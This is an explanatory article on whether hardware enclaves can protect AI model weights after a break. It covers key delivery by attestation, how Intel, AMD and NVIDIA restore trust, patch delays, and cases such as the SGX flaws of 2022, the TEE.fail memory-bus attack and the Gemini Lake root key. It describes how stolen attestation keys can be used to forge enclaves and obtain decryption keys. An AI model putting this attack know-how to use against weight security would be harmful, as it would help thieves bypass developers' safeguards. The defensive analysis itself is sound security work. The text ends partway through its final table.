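# Can a broken enclave be repaired in time to protect AI model weights?

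## What does an enclave promise to the owner of model weights?

An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, with encrypted memory, where code and data should stay hidden from whoever operates the machine. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, a term that covers both small protected programs and whole virtual machines. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to rent a server without letting its owner read their data. More recently, AI developers have begun testing them as a way to protect model weights on machines that belong to someone else. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* defines model weights as the trained parameters, or numbers, that encode a model's capabilities, and lists their theft as one possible result of a successful attack. When enclaves break, chip makers repair them, but a thief who copied the weights before the repair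 still has them.

Suppose a government institute wants to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities on its own machines. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that in such tests, usually either the evaluator hands over its test prompts, which the developer may then see in advance, or the developer hands over its weights. An enclave offers a way around this choice, because the institute's machine would hold and run the model while the institute's staff would see only the results.

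Trials of this idea have so far not exposed secret weights to an operator with a reason to steal them. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for joint computations on private data, ran one with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own. Proposing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files into the enclave, compute and return the result. Isaac and colleagues describe a 2026 pilot that used a proprietary model, Gemini Flash Lite, but ran it in Google's own cloud, so the secret weights stayed on the developer's hardware.

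SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini generally available for companies' and governments' own data centres, in a version for air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection. NVIDIA has since described a preview in which Gemini runs inside an enclave on Blackwell chips at such sites.

### Why the weights lie open while the model runs

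Running a model means multiplying its weights with the user's input, layer after layer, to produce an output. The fullest public account of how to do this inside an enclave is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular. According to the paper, the largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and the processor needs the actual value of each one it uses. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size and for the speed that users expect. Encryption can therefore protect the weights on a disk or a network cable, but they have to be unencrypted during use, and the enclave is meant to be the only place where they are.

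Anyone who obtains a model's weights unencrypted can run it on any machine with enough suitable chips, whether or not the developer is involved. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), for example, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running, with authorisation, on the laboratory's own supercomputer, Venado, on a classified network. The hardware can be modest. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a run of GLM-5.1, an open model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up about 744 gigabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard disk.

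Someone who steals the weights also escapes some of the developer's safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for misuse and restricting access to vetted users among the measures that keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors. The developer applies both through the service that offers the model, so they don't cover a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is still present in the stolen weights, but the thief can try to train it away.

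### How the decryption key reaches the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Their design lets the encrypted file travel freely and concentrates on the key that opens it. In the normal course of events:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with another key that stays in a key server. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls a model packaged in this way inert until it reaches a verified enclave.
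2. The operator of the outside machine starts the enclave with a loader program. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone can take it apart, and all parties should be able to read its source code. Ideally each can also build it and get an identical file, so that nobody has to trust the party who compiled it.
3. The hardware measures the code as it loads, that is, it computes a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the code changes.
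4. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware issues an attestation: a statement of the measurement, the patch level of the machine and the fresh public key, signed with the machine's attestation key. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip maker.
5. The developer's key server checks the signature, the certificates, the measurement and the patch level. If all are in order, it recovers the data key, encrypts it with the fresh public key and sends it back.
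6. The enclave opens the message with its private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The operator carries all of this traffic and may record it, but the recording is useless without the private key from step 4, which never leaves the enclave. The order of the steps also matters because, as Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a system that loads weights before anyone has checked the attestation holds secrets for a time on a machine that no outside party has verified.

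Several products supply the hardware part. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single application. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a virtual machine with its own operating system, and SEV-SNP does the same on AMD's server processors. NVIDIA's confidential computing, introduced with the H100, extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's arithmetic. Early enclaves had memory limits that made machine learning difficult, according to *Attestable Audits* (2025), and the move from single applications to virtual machines eased those limits.

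A large model usually needs a processor enclave and GPU enclaves together. In one common arrangement, the processor enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them to it. The GPU has its own attestation key, so the developer can check both devices. Enclaves slow ordinary use by only 5 to 7 per cent, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells enclave hosting, because the GPU itself computes at full speed and encryption slows only its link to the processor. For GLM-5.1 with tools attached that let an auditor look inside the model, the slowdown rose to between 33 and 38 per cent, mainly because those tools require far more traffic over that link.

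How well an enclave protects the weights depends a good deal on where the key server runs. A cloud company's built-in key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. A server on the developer's own premises avoids this risk, but the developer must then write the attestation check itself, and an error in the check could let an impostor obtain the key. The key server can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never exists outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this arrangement is in effect required by the two highest of the five security levels for model weights drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation. An air-gapped site has fewer options, since an enclave there cannot connect to a server at the developer's offices.

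### What has to hold

An enclave's trusted computing base is all the hardware, microcode (the processor's lowest layer of instructions), firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure. For a frontier model, this includes the processor and the GPU, their firmware, the driver between them, the operating system inside the virtual machine, the program that runs the model and every library it uses. A fault in just one of these can expose the weights.

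The attestation covers only what the hardware measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives an example from a service that processes users' messages in enclaves. The system read configuration files after the measurement, so an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used one to load hostile code without making the attestation fail.

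Physical access is a more basic difficulty. Gloria Z notes that the designers of this hardware had software attacks in mind, such as an administrator with full privileges trying to read another party's memory, and that operators rely on cameras and locked cages to stop people from tampering with the chips. When an outside evaluator, customer or government hosts the model, the host controls those physical protections and might also be the attacker.

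The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make access by the machine's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". This promise is partly about cost, so its strength depends on what the enclave contains. An attack too expensive to be worth mounting against one company's customer records might cost little compared with training a frontier model.

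### What an attacker can take

If the promise fails, the loss depends on what the attacker has extracted, meaning copied out of the enclave in readable form. The attacker could have extracted the attestation key, the data key or the weights.

The attestation key is used only for signing and can't decrypt the weights, but an attacker who steals it can impersonate an enclave. As Gloria Z explains, whoever holds the hardware's key can in principle produce valid attestations for any measurement, without having the chip at hand. The attacker can use an ordinary computer to write a statement that it is a fully patched enclave running the approved loader, insert their own public key, sign the statement with the stolen key and send it to the developer's key server. The server accepts the signature and returns the data key. To steal the weights, the attacker also needs the encrypted file, which a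 hosting operator already has, and a key server that still accepts the stolen key's signature. Once the theft is known, the developer has a chance to stop the attack, because the chip maker can issue new keys and key servers can refuse the old one.

An attacker who has the data key can skip the impersonation. The key is only 32 bytes long in a common form of encryption, and it decrypts every copy of the file that the developer encrypted with it, including copies stolen long before. This works on any computer, without attestation or a request to the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may collect encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them, and they advise against using one key for many copies of a model. A developer can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but anyone who already has the old file and the old key still effectively has the model.

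The weights themselves can also leak, for instance through a bug in the loader or a hardware flaw that exposes the enclave's memory. An attacker who gets them this way needs neither key. Hundreds of gigabytes take longer to move than a 32-byte key, so the developer may have some chance of noticing. But once the copy is complete, the developer has nothing left to withhold, and the thief can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

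Chip makers can replace a broken enclave's keys and fix its code, after which a developer may reasonably trust it with the next model. The repair protects a model that was inside during the break only if nobody had finished copying it, and the developer may never find out whether somebody had. If weights, unlike keys, cannot be replaced after a break, how quickly would a repair have to come to protect them, and how hard to break should an enclave be before a developer puts weights in it?

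## How do chip makers restore trust in an enclave after a break?

When a chip maker learns of a flaw in its enclaves, it has to fix the machines and give a developer's key server a way to distinguish the fixed machines from the others. The key server has to check because the operator installs the fix, and the operator may be the attacker. Intel calls its procedure for both tasks trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. These recoveries have become fairly routine. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* dates the company's recovery number 17 to February 2024 and number 21 to February 2026.

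### Intel's procedure, from the flaw to the new certificates

Suppose a researcher tells Intel about a flaw that lets an operator read an enclave's memory. If the flaw is in software or firmware, Intel can correct the code. If it is in the hardware, nobody can rewire a chip already in a data centre, but Anati (2016) notes in *TEE*, a talk on Intel's enclaves, that new microcode can get around many such flaws.

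Intel then raises the security version number of the part it has fixed. The microcode, several start-up modules and the enclave software each have their own number, which counts security fixes. Intel defines a machine's TCB level as the combination of all these numbers, so one unpatched part can keep the whole machine at an older level.

After the operator installs a microcode or firmware update, the processor derives new keys from a secret inside the chip. These include a provisioning key, which the machine uses to prove to Intel that its chip is genuine and has the update, and sealing keys, which it uses to encrypt data that an enclave stores on disk between runs. In the design that Anati described, the machine also had to register a new attestation key with Intel's server. Today the operator has to collect new certificates for the machines' keys from Intel's online service.

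Verifiers also need to know that the old level is no longer good enough, so Intel publishes a signed file called TCB info. Fortanix, which sells enclave software, describes the file as a summary of the existing security updates and the versions considered insecure. A key server compares each attestation with this file and can refuse or flag a machine that still reports the old level.

The February 2026 recovery, for example, addressed flaws in the TDX module, Intel software that manages TDX's protected virtual machines. On several families of server processors, the module could read or write outside the memory meant for it. Intel disclosed the flaws on 10 February, pointed operators to a new version of the module and released the new TCB info the same day.

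Mistakes in the TCB info affect everyone who relies on it. After recovery number 19, in May 2025, Intel's service required a BIOS (motherboard start-up firmware) update on some machines that needed only a simpler one. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel dated the correction to early August and told operators to fetch new certificates afterwards. The error at least made the service too strict, so it denied the best rating to machines that had the fix.

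### Why an unpatched machine cannot pass as patched

AMD's older enclaves, SEV and SEV-ES, relied on the security firmware to report its own version number, according to *TCB versioning*, a documentation page from the enclave software company enclaive. An attacker who controlled old firmware could in principle make it report any number. Intel's SGX and AMD's newer SEV-SNP instead make the keys depend on the version.

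A toy example shows how this works. It has five firmware versions and a one-way hash function, H. Anyone can compute H of a number quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to get from the result back to the number. The chip contains a root secret, R, and each version has its own key:

K5 = H(R), K4 = H(K5), K3 = H(K4), K2 = H(K3), K1 = H(K2)

When the machine starts, circuits that the firmware cannot change check the chip maker's signature on the firmware, read the version number in the signed file and give the firmware the key for that version only. Firmware version 3 receives K3, which it can hash to get K2, and it can hash K2 to get K1. It can't get K4, because reversing the hash is computationally infeasible. The operator can't relabel version 3 as version 4 either, because any change to the file invalidates the signature.

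In the toy example, the chip maker also knows R, so it can compute the same keys and issue a certificate for each version. Each certificate contains the public key that verifies that version's signatures. If an attacker signs a report with K3 but labels it "version 4", the key server checks the signature against the version 4 certificate, and the check fails.

Newer firmware can compute the older keys because a patched machine has to read the files it stored before the patch. Anati gives this reason for Intel's design, and enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* describes the same arrangement in AMD's design. Real chips are more complicated than the example because they combine the version numbers of several parts.

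Suppose an attacker used a flaw in version 3 to extract K3, and the chip maker has since shipped version 4, which closes the flaw. The attacker's position is now as follows:

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Open files that this chip encrypted under versions 1 to 3 | Works, because K3 also yields K2 and K1 |
| Open files that this chip encrypted under version 4 | Fails, because this needs K4 |
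| Sign a false attestation as version 3 or lower | The signature is valid, and the key server's policy decides whether the attacker receives anything |
| Sign a false attestation as version 4 | Fails, because this needs K4 |
| Install version 4 and extract K4 in the same way | Fails, unless version 4 has a flaw of its own |

K3 comes from one chip's root secret, so it can't decrypt anything that another chip encrypted. But an attacker who has K3 can impersonate an enclave for as long as a key server accepts version 3, even if every honest operator has installed version 4.

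### Who decides which machines are good enough

Engineers call whoever checks an attestation and acts on the result the relying party. For model weights, this is the developer, through its key server. Intel's services rate the machine, but the developer chooses which ratings to accept. Intel's *Platform TCB* gives the main ones:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest patches, and no known security advisory applies to it |
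| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine has the latest patches, but the operator has to change a hardware setting to close a known weakness |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine has the latest patches, but only changes to the code inside the enclave can close a known weakness |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks patches from the latest recovery |

Intel combines these labels when more than one applies. A fully patched machine can therefore get less than the best rating. For example, under several advisories, Intel rates a machine ConfigurationNeeded if hyper-threading is switched on. Hyper-threading lets one processor core work on two streams of instructions at once.

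The SWHardeningNeeded status leaves more work to the relying party, because Intel's verification data can't show whether the enclave's code contains the necessary protections. A model developer can determine this from the loader's measurement, as long as it keeps its own record of which loaders are safe on which machines.

*Platform TCB* also contains sample policies. A relying party can reject every machine whose TCB level dates from before a chosen day, or every machine to which certain advisories apply. Another sample accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the date of its TCB level. Intel explains that cloud companies need time to patch all their machines, and their customers may have to accept an outdated status "within well-defined limits" to stay in business.

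A relying party can also be too lenient about which machines it trusts. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on SGX, that PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, trusted machines with an out-of-date status. This let customers with unpatched computers keep watching films, but it also let attackers keep using flaws that Intel had already fixed.

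### Grace periods

Relying parties often allow a grace period in which unpatched machines still pass attestation. Without one, every unpatched machine would become "out of date" on the day of disclosure, and a service could lose a large share of its users at once. In the early years of SGX, Intel's server checked every attestation, so the same grace period applied to everyone. Intel acknowledges that some software vendors wanted a longer period, some a shorter one and some none. Under the current system, the relying party can download the verification data, check attestations itself and set its own grace period.

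By default, Intel provides new TCB info to relying parties 12 months after it discloses a flaw. This applies to a relying party that requests "standard" data or doesn't specify, while one that requests "early" data receives the new info on the day of disclosure. (Intel's guide to grace periods, which predates this schedule, gives six to eight weeks.) For the flaws disclosed on 10 February 2026, the default data changes on 10 February 2027. So in October 2026, a key server on the default setting can still rate a machine without the February fixes as up to date.

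Many operators cache Intel's files locally, which can add to the delay. A file typically remains valid for 30 days, so an operator can extend the grace period by not refreshing the cache. Intel's checking software also has an option to accept expired files. If a developer gets its TCB info through the host's cache, a hostile host may have about a month in which an unpatched machine still passes. At an air-gapped site, someone has to carry in each new set of files.

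The argument for a grace period is weaker for model weights than for films. PowerDVD's maker could not follow up with each customer, but a developer with weights at a dozen outside sites can contact every operator. It can request the early data, accept only the newest level and let the model stop at any site that hasn't patched. The key server checks a machine before it sends the data key, so even under this strict policy, an enclave that already holds the weights keeps running on an unpatched machine until it has to attest again or someone shuts it down.

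### Updates without a reboot

An operator can load new microcode onto a running machine, but on older SGX systems that had already started an enclave, the update did not appear in the attestation until the next reboot. Intel (2021) explains that an enclave is only as secure as the oldest microcode that has run it, or that created anything it relies on. The attestation therefore reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave since the machine started.

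Intel later added an instruction, EUPDATESVN, that often makes the reboot unnecessary. The operator loads the microcode, shuts down all SGX enclaves, clears their protected memory and runs the instruction. The processor confirms that the memory is empty, generates a new key for the enclave data it moves out to ordinary memory, and adopts the new version number. The enclaves can then start again.

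Operators can similarly update the TDX module without restarting the machine, but only if the software managing the virtual machines supports it. Some fixes take full effect only when the BIOS loads them, so they always require a restart.

If the update shuts the enclave down, the weights have to be loaded again. The restarted enclave attests under the new version, and the key server can require that version before it releases the data key. A service that has to stay online needs to move its users to other machines during the update.

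### How AMD and NVIDIA handle the same problem

AMD's processors sign attestations with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines as a private key "unique to each AMD chip running a specific TCB version". The key's certificate lists separate patch levels for the boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware, the microcode and other parts. AMD's server generates certificates on request, and operators can fetch them even for patch levels that AMD has not yet released. A machine can then attest under the new version as soon as the operator installs it, without waiting for AMD's server.

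A VCEK certificate is valid for seven years, much longer than a firmware version is likely to stay secure. A key server therefore can't treat a valid certificate as proof of a safe machine. It has to check the patch levels against its own minimum.

AMD also publishes a revocation list for each product line. Lists in this standard format identify certificates by serial number, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. The list therefore seems better suited to revoking AMD's own signing certificates than to blocking one compromised chip. To block a single chip, a developer would probably have to keep a list of banned chips.

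Cloud companies can use the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key instead of the VCEK. According to enclaive, this key comes from a seed that AMD holds for each cloud company, whereas the VCEK comes from a secret in the individual chip.

The version numbers may not reflect every fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from November and December 2025 and a separate "platform info" bit that marks them. For EPYC 7003 server processors, AMD left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a key server that checked only this number could not distinguish machines with the fix from those without it.

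NVIDIA relies on lists of approved firmware and on certificate revocation to restore trust in its GPUs. It publishes a signed file of reference values for each version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes how a verifier compares these values with the GPU's own measurements. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the one in its report, and that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates involved, including those behind the reference files. NVIDIA can withdraw its approval of a faulty driver by revoking the certificate for that driver's reference file, while the GPU's own certificate stays valid.

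Verifiers check for revocations through an online service, which NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes as real-time. In its example, a response is valid for one day. A key server that queries the service daily would detect a revocation much sooner than one that waits for Intel's default data, but an air-gapped verifier can't reach the service. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning in the attestation result.

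The remedy depends on what NVIDIA has revoked. If the problem is an old driver or firmware, the operator can install a newer version, and NVIDIA blocks some downgrades. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* notes that systems with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own chain, the company's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement.

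A developer whose model runs across both kinds of enclave needs a current policy for each. An up-to-date Intel processor does little to protect the model if the GPU next to it runs a driver with a known leak.

### What a recovery restores, and on what conditions

When the operator has installed the fix and the key server insists on the new version, a recovery restores:

- trust in future attestations, because the old keys can't sign for the new version;
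- the secrecy of data that the developer sends afterwards, as far as the repaired flaw is concerned;
- the secrecy of files that the machine encrypts under its new keys, though not of older files, which the old keys still open.

This depends on several assumptions:

- New microcode or firmware can fix the flaw. *Platform TCB* points out that nobody can change the processor's circuits or the fuses that hold its keys after manufacture, and some flaws have no patch.
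- The maker still supports the product. After a set date, Intel no longer supplies updates to the broad market, although it may offer them for a fee.
- The chip rejects firmware that its maker did not sign. AMD had to repair a fault in this check, which could have let an administrator load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality of SEV-SNP.
- The root secret is still secret. Whoever has R in the toy example can compute the key for every version, including versions that don't exist yet, so raising the version number achieves nothing. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report extracting this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. On Intel's side, heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reported that the researcher Mark Ermolov had read a root provisioning key out of a processor, though it considered an attack unlikely.

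## How long does the repair take, and which breaks have no repair?

A recovery protects the weights only once it is complete, so their owner also needs to know how long an attacker has before then. This exposure window runs from when anyone first discovers the flaw until the affected machines have the fix or key servers refuse to give them keys. Nobody can measure the whole window, because an attacker who finds a flaw first has no reason to announce it, so the available figures start on the day the flaw becomes public.

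### How long patches took to reach SGX machines

The largest measurement is several years old. For their survey of SGX attacks, van Schaik and colleagues collected every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers' notes on the updates were inconsistent, so the researchers used software to search the files for Intel's microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first fix on a particular device for one of six SGX flaws that undermined attestation.

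The median manufacturer took 52 days to release a fix after a flaw was disclosed. HP's median delay was 25 days, and Lenovo's was 125. Some products got the fix before the flaw became public, while others got it many months later.

Users probably stayed exposed for longer than these figures suggest. The researchers assumed that every product that could get a patch had one by the end of the survey, and they recorded when the manufacturer posted an update, which can be long before anyone installs it. Owners have to install BIOS updates by hand, and a failed update can damage the motherboard. The figures could also overstate the delay, because manufacturers sometimes removed old updates from their websites, so the earliest fix the researchers found may not have been the first.

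Microsoft distributed the same microcode through Windows. The updates for half of the flaws arrived within a week, and the slowest took 83 days. But Windows loads microcode late during start-up, after the processor has derived its keys. Under the attestation scheme of the time, a machine with only the Windows update therefore counted as out of date even though it had the fix.

These were mostly consumer and business computers. A company that hosts model weights has staff to install updates and fewer kinds of machine to look after, so the 52-day figure may not apply to a data centre. The study has no separate AMD figure for security fixes. Across all new microcode, the median time to reach a product's BIOS was 98 days for AMD and 61 for Intel.

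### Newer servers

Some updates no longer depend on the BIOS. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists how each fix reaches each family of processors. A fourth-generation Xeon server, which supports TDX, needed fixes in four of the five recoveries from February 2024 to February 2026. In three of those four, at least one fix could appear in the attestation only after the operator installed a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer. In the fourth, in February 2026, a new TDX module was enough.

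Cloud companies don't appear to publish how quickly they install these fixes, and Intel has given them more time to install them. According to Fortanix, outdated verification data used to remain valid for at most about six weeks after its replacement appeared. Intel extended this period to six months for a recovery in March 2024, then to the current twelve months for a recovery in November 2024.

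After Fortanix complained about the longer delay, Intel introduced numbered sets of verification data. A developer can now request the data for recovery 21, for example, and the host can't substitute an older file. A developer willing to reject machines that fail verification therefore controls the part of the exposure window that follows disclosure.

### The flaws of August 2022

On 9 August 2022, researchers published flaws that let an attacker take an SGX enclave's secrets, including the keys that sign attestations. Code for one of the attacks was also public. Two months later, van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel's service still gave affected machines its best rating, "trusted". Intel had planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, seven months after the disclosure.

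During such a delay, patching honest operators' machines doesn't protect a shared secret, because an attacker can buy a vulnerable computer, leave it unpatched and request the secret like anyone else. The researchers did this with their own machine and extracted the master key of the Secret Network, a blockchain that runs in SGX enclaves.

After the researchers reported their findings, Intel brought the recovery forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' SGX.Fail website, lists 5 December 2021 as the date of the first private report to Intel. Even the machines in the November recovery were therefore exposed for at least 359 days, 247 before the flaw became public and 112 afterwards.

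Some SGX users could act without waiting for Intel. The Secret Network's developers stopped admitting new machines three days after the researchers confirmed that the attack worked on the network, and a month later they readmitted processor types without the flaw. On the day a flaw is disclosed, a model developer could likewise have its key server refuse the affected processors.

Refusing unpatched machines interrupts service. If each of the three BIOS updates for the fourth-generation Xeon had taken 52 days, as in the older study, a developer that refused unpatched machines from the day of disclosure would have kept its model off those servers for 156 days, or about a fifth of two years. An evaluator who needs the model for a week can probably wait. A customer who uses it every day will press the developer to accept vulnerable machines, and van Schaik and colleagues argue that market forces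 push companies towards this choice. Refusing machines also does not protect the model during the 247 days before disclosure, when the developer had no reason to refuse any.

### TEE.fail reads the memory traffic

All of these flaws had patches. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on fully patched machines.

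Server processors with enclaves encrypt what they write to memory. But the memory modules sit outside the processor, and someone with access to the machine can insert a device between the two. *Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes building such a device for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. It cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. The new device works with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

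The device records encrypted traffic but can't decrypt it. The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same place in memory always has the same encrypted form. For example, if an enclave stores the answer to a yes-or-no question, an observer who has learned what an encrypted "yes" looks like can recognise the next one without the key.

A private key is far too long to guess in this way, but software often processes it in small pieces. In the code that the researchers attacked, each piece selected an entry from a table. They worked out the encrypted form of every entry, observed which entries the processor fetched while producing a single signature, and reassembled the key from that sequence.

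The researchers obtained Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which is used to certify the attestation keys on one machine. With it, they could certify their own attestation key and sign false statements for both SGX and TDX. The machine had Intel's best rating, UpToDate, so the forgeries would have passed even the strictest policy on patch levels. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. A developer who checks both the processor and the GPU could therefore send the data key to a machine with no protection.

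The weights themselves are probably a poor target for this method, because each encrypted block of memory holds several weights, which can take too many combinations of values for an attacker to list. But an attacker who has the encrypted file needs only a key to read it. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key from an application's enclave without using the attestation key. If a model's loader handles its own private key in a similar way, an attacker might extract that key and use it to decrypt the developer's message containing the data key.

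Intel accepted deterministic encryption to protect more memory. Its earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, according to Chuang and colleagues, but it supported only 512 megabytes, while the server design supports up to a terabyte. A large model needs the bigger memory. AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides the encrypted data from the software that manages the virtual machines, but not from a device on the memory connection. The researchers extracted signing keys on those processors too.

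### Why Intel and AMD leave physical attacks out

Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the encryption circuits in current processors, so the weakness will last as long as the chips do. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the work concerns fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason.

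Both companies expect the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, partly defends this. It says that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and that an intruder would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know about it. But the post estimates that the attack itself takes about 15 minutes, so almost all of the protection comes from the data centre's physical security. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

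The exclusion makes sense for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and fears a rogue administrator or a remote intruder. But for a developer who sends weights to an outside host, the excluded attack is one of the main reasons to want an enclave.

### What can anyone do about one stolen platform key?

If a developer learns that someone has extracted a particular machine's Provisioning Certification Key, the key server can refuse that machine, because Intel's attestations contain an identifier for each processor. This also shuts out the machine's owner, who may be innocent.

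The owner could try to get a new key instead. A later recovery that raises the processor's patch level should leave the thief with a key for an outdated version. That helps if the thief has lost access to the machine, for example because it is now in a locked room. But a host who carried out the attack can repeat it after the update.

A factory reset of SGX also gives the machine a new platform identifier, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The post describes an Intel scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a given identifier. After a reset, the old statement would no longer apply, and a forger with the old key would lack a current statement. Intel had not released the tools for this when the post appeared, and the scheme depends on the operator's honesty.

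All of these remedies require someone to notice the theft, but the listening device only copies traffic, and the machine's attestation looks the same afterwards. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract the key months or years before installation, for instance from a processor later sold second-hand. Elod asks which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take and whether a physical inspection followed by locking up the machine would be enough. The question had no public reply by November 2025.

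Chuang and colleagues recommend that users check where a machine is located, or accept only processors on a list of those they know to be in secure places. The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine runs in its cloud, while Google had no equivalent for its standard TDX and SEV-SNP machines. An attacker could run Google's published firmware on a machine at home, and a verifier couldn't distinguish it from one in Google's cloud. A list of processors would exclude the attacker's machine, but a key stolen from a listed machine would still work.

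### The Gemini Lake root key

TEE.fail gives the attacker a key that Intel can at least replace. On 31 March 2026, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced a break closer to the root secret in the chip's fuses. He had extracted what he called the Global Wrapping Key from a machine with an Intel Gemini Lake processor. That key decrypts the chip's own SGX root key, which the chip stores in encrypted form.

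The announcement addressed an objection from Intel. When Ermolov claimed to have extracted an SGX root key in 2024, Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted and that, even decrypted, it would apply to only one system. According to CyberMaterial, a security news site, Ermolov said that all chips with the same microarchitecture share the wrapping key. If so, anyone with the wrapping key can decrypt the root key of any Gemini Lake chip after extracting the encrypted root key from that chip.

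Intel (2026) did not deny the extraction but argued that Ermolov had physical access to a machine that lacked the latest fixes and whose manufacturer had not turned on a recommended write protection. He had entered through flaws that Intel addressed years ago, some dating from 2017. Intel says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which it sells as Pentium Silver and Celeron J and N processors. These are low-power chips for inexpensive computers. Intel also says that TDX is not affected.

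Intel (2022), in an advisory revised in April 2026, credits Ermolov with the discovery, rates the vulnerability's severity as medium and offers no mitigations beyond configuration advice. Ermolov draws a broader conclusion, and the security blog Unmitigated Risk quotes him as writing that "the HW Root of Trust approach is not unshakable". The blog agrees that no microcode can change the fuses but notes that nobody has demonstrated the attack on current server processors. The two accounts are compatible, since Ermolov showed that a root secret can be extracted from a chip, and Intel is right that this chip has little to do with the ones that run large models.

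Someone who holds a Gemini Lake root key could still exploit a careless developer. A forger needs only the chip's identity, so it does not matter that a Celeron is unsuitable for running a frontier model. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine Intel enclave, it might send the forger the data key. Intel's response in its attestation service would not necessarily prevent this, because Intel described the changes for the first affected version on its forum as "informational", a reference to the advisory. A key server that accepts only the Xeon processors the developer expects would refuse the forgery.

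Intel eventually stops servicing such chips. Once a product passes the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel no longer assesses it for flaws, and from the next recovery onwards it no longer gives the product a positive attestation result. Developers who use the delayed verification data will see this change later.

### Four kinds of break

For an owner of model weights, these cases fall into four kinds, according to whether a repair exists and whether it came in time:

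| Kind of break | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patched before use | The TDX flaws of February 2026, if nobody exploited them before the fix | Require the new version |
| Patched after use | The SGX flaws of August 2022 | Require the new version, and assume that secrets on affected machines may have leaked |
| Fixable only in new hardware | The Gemini Lake root key | Refuse that family of processors |
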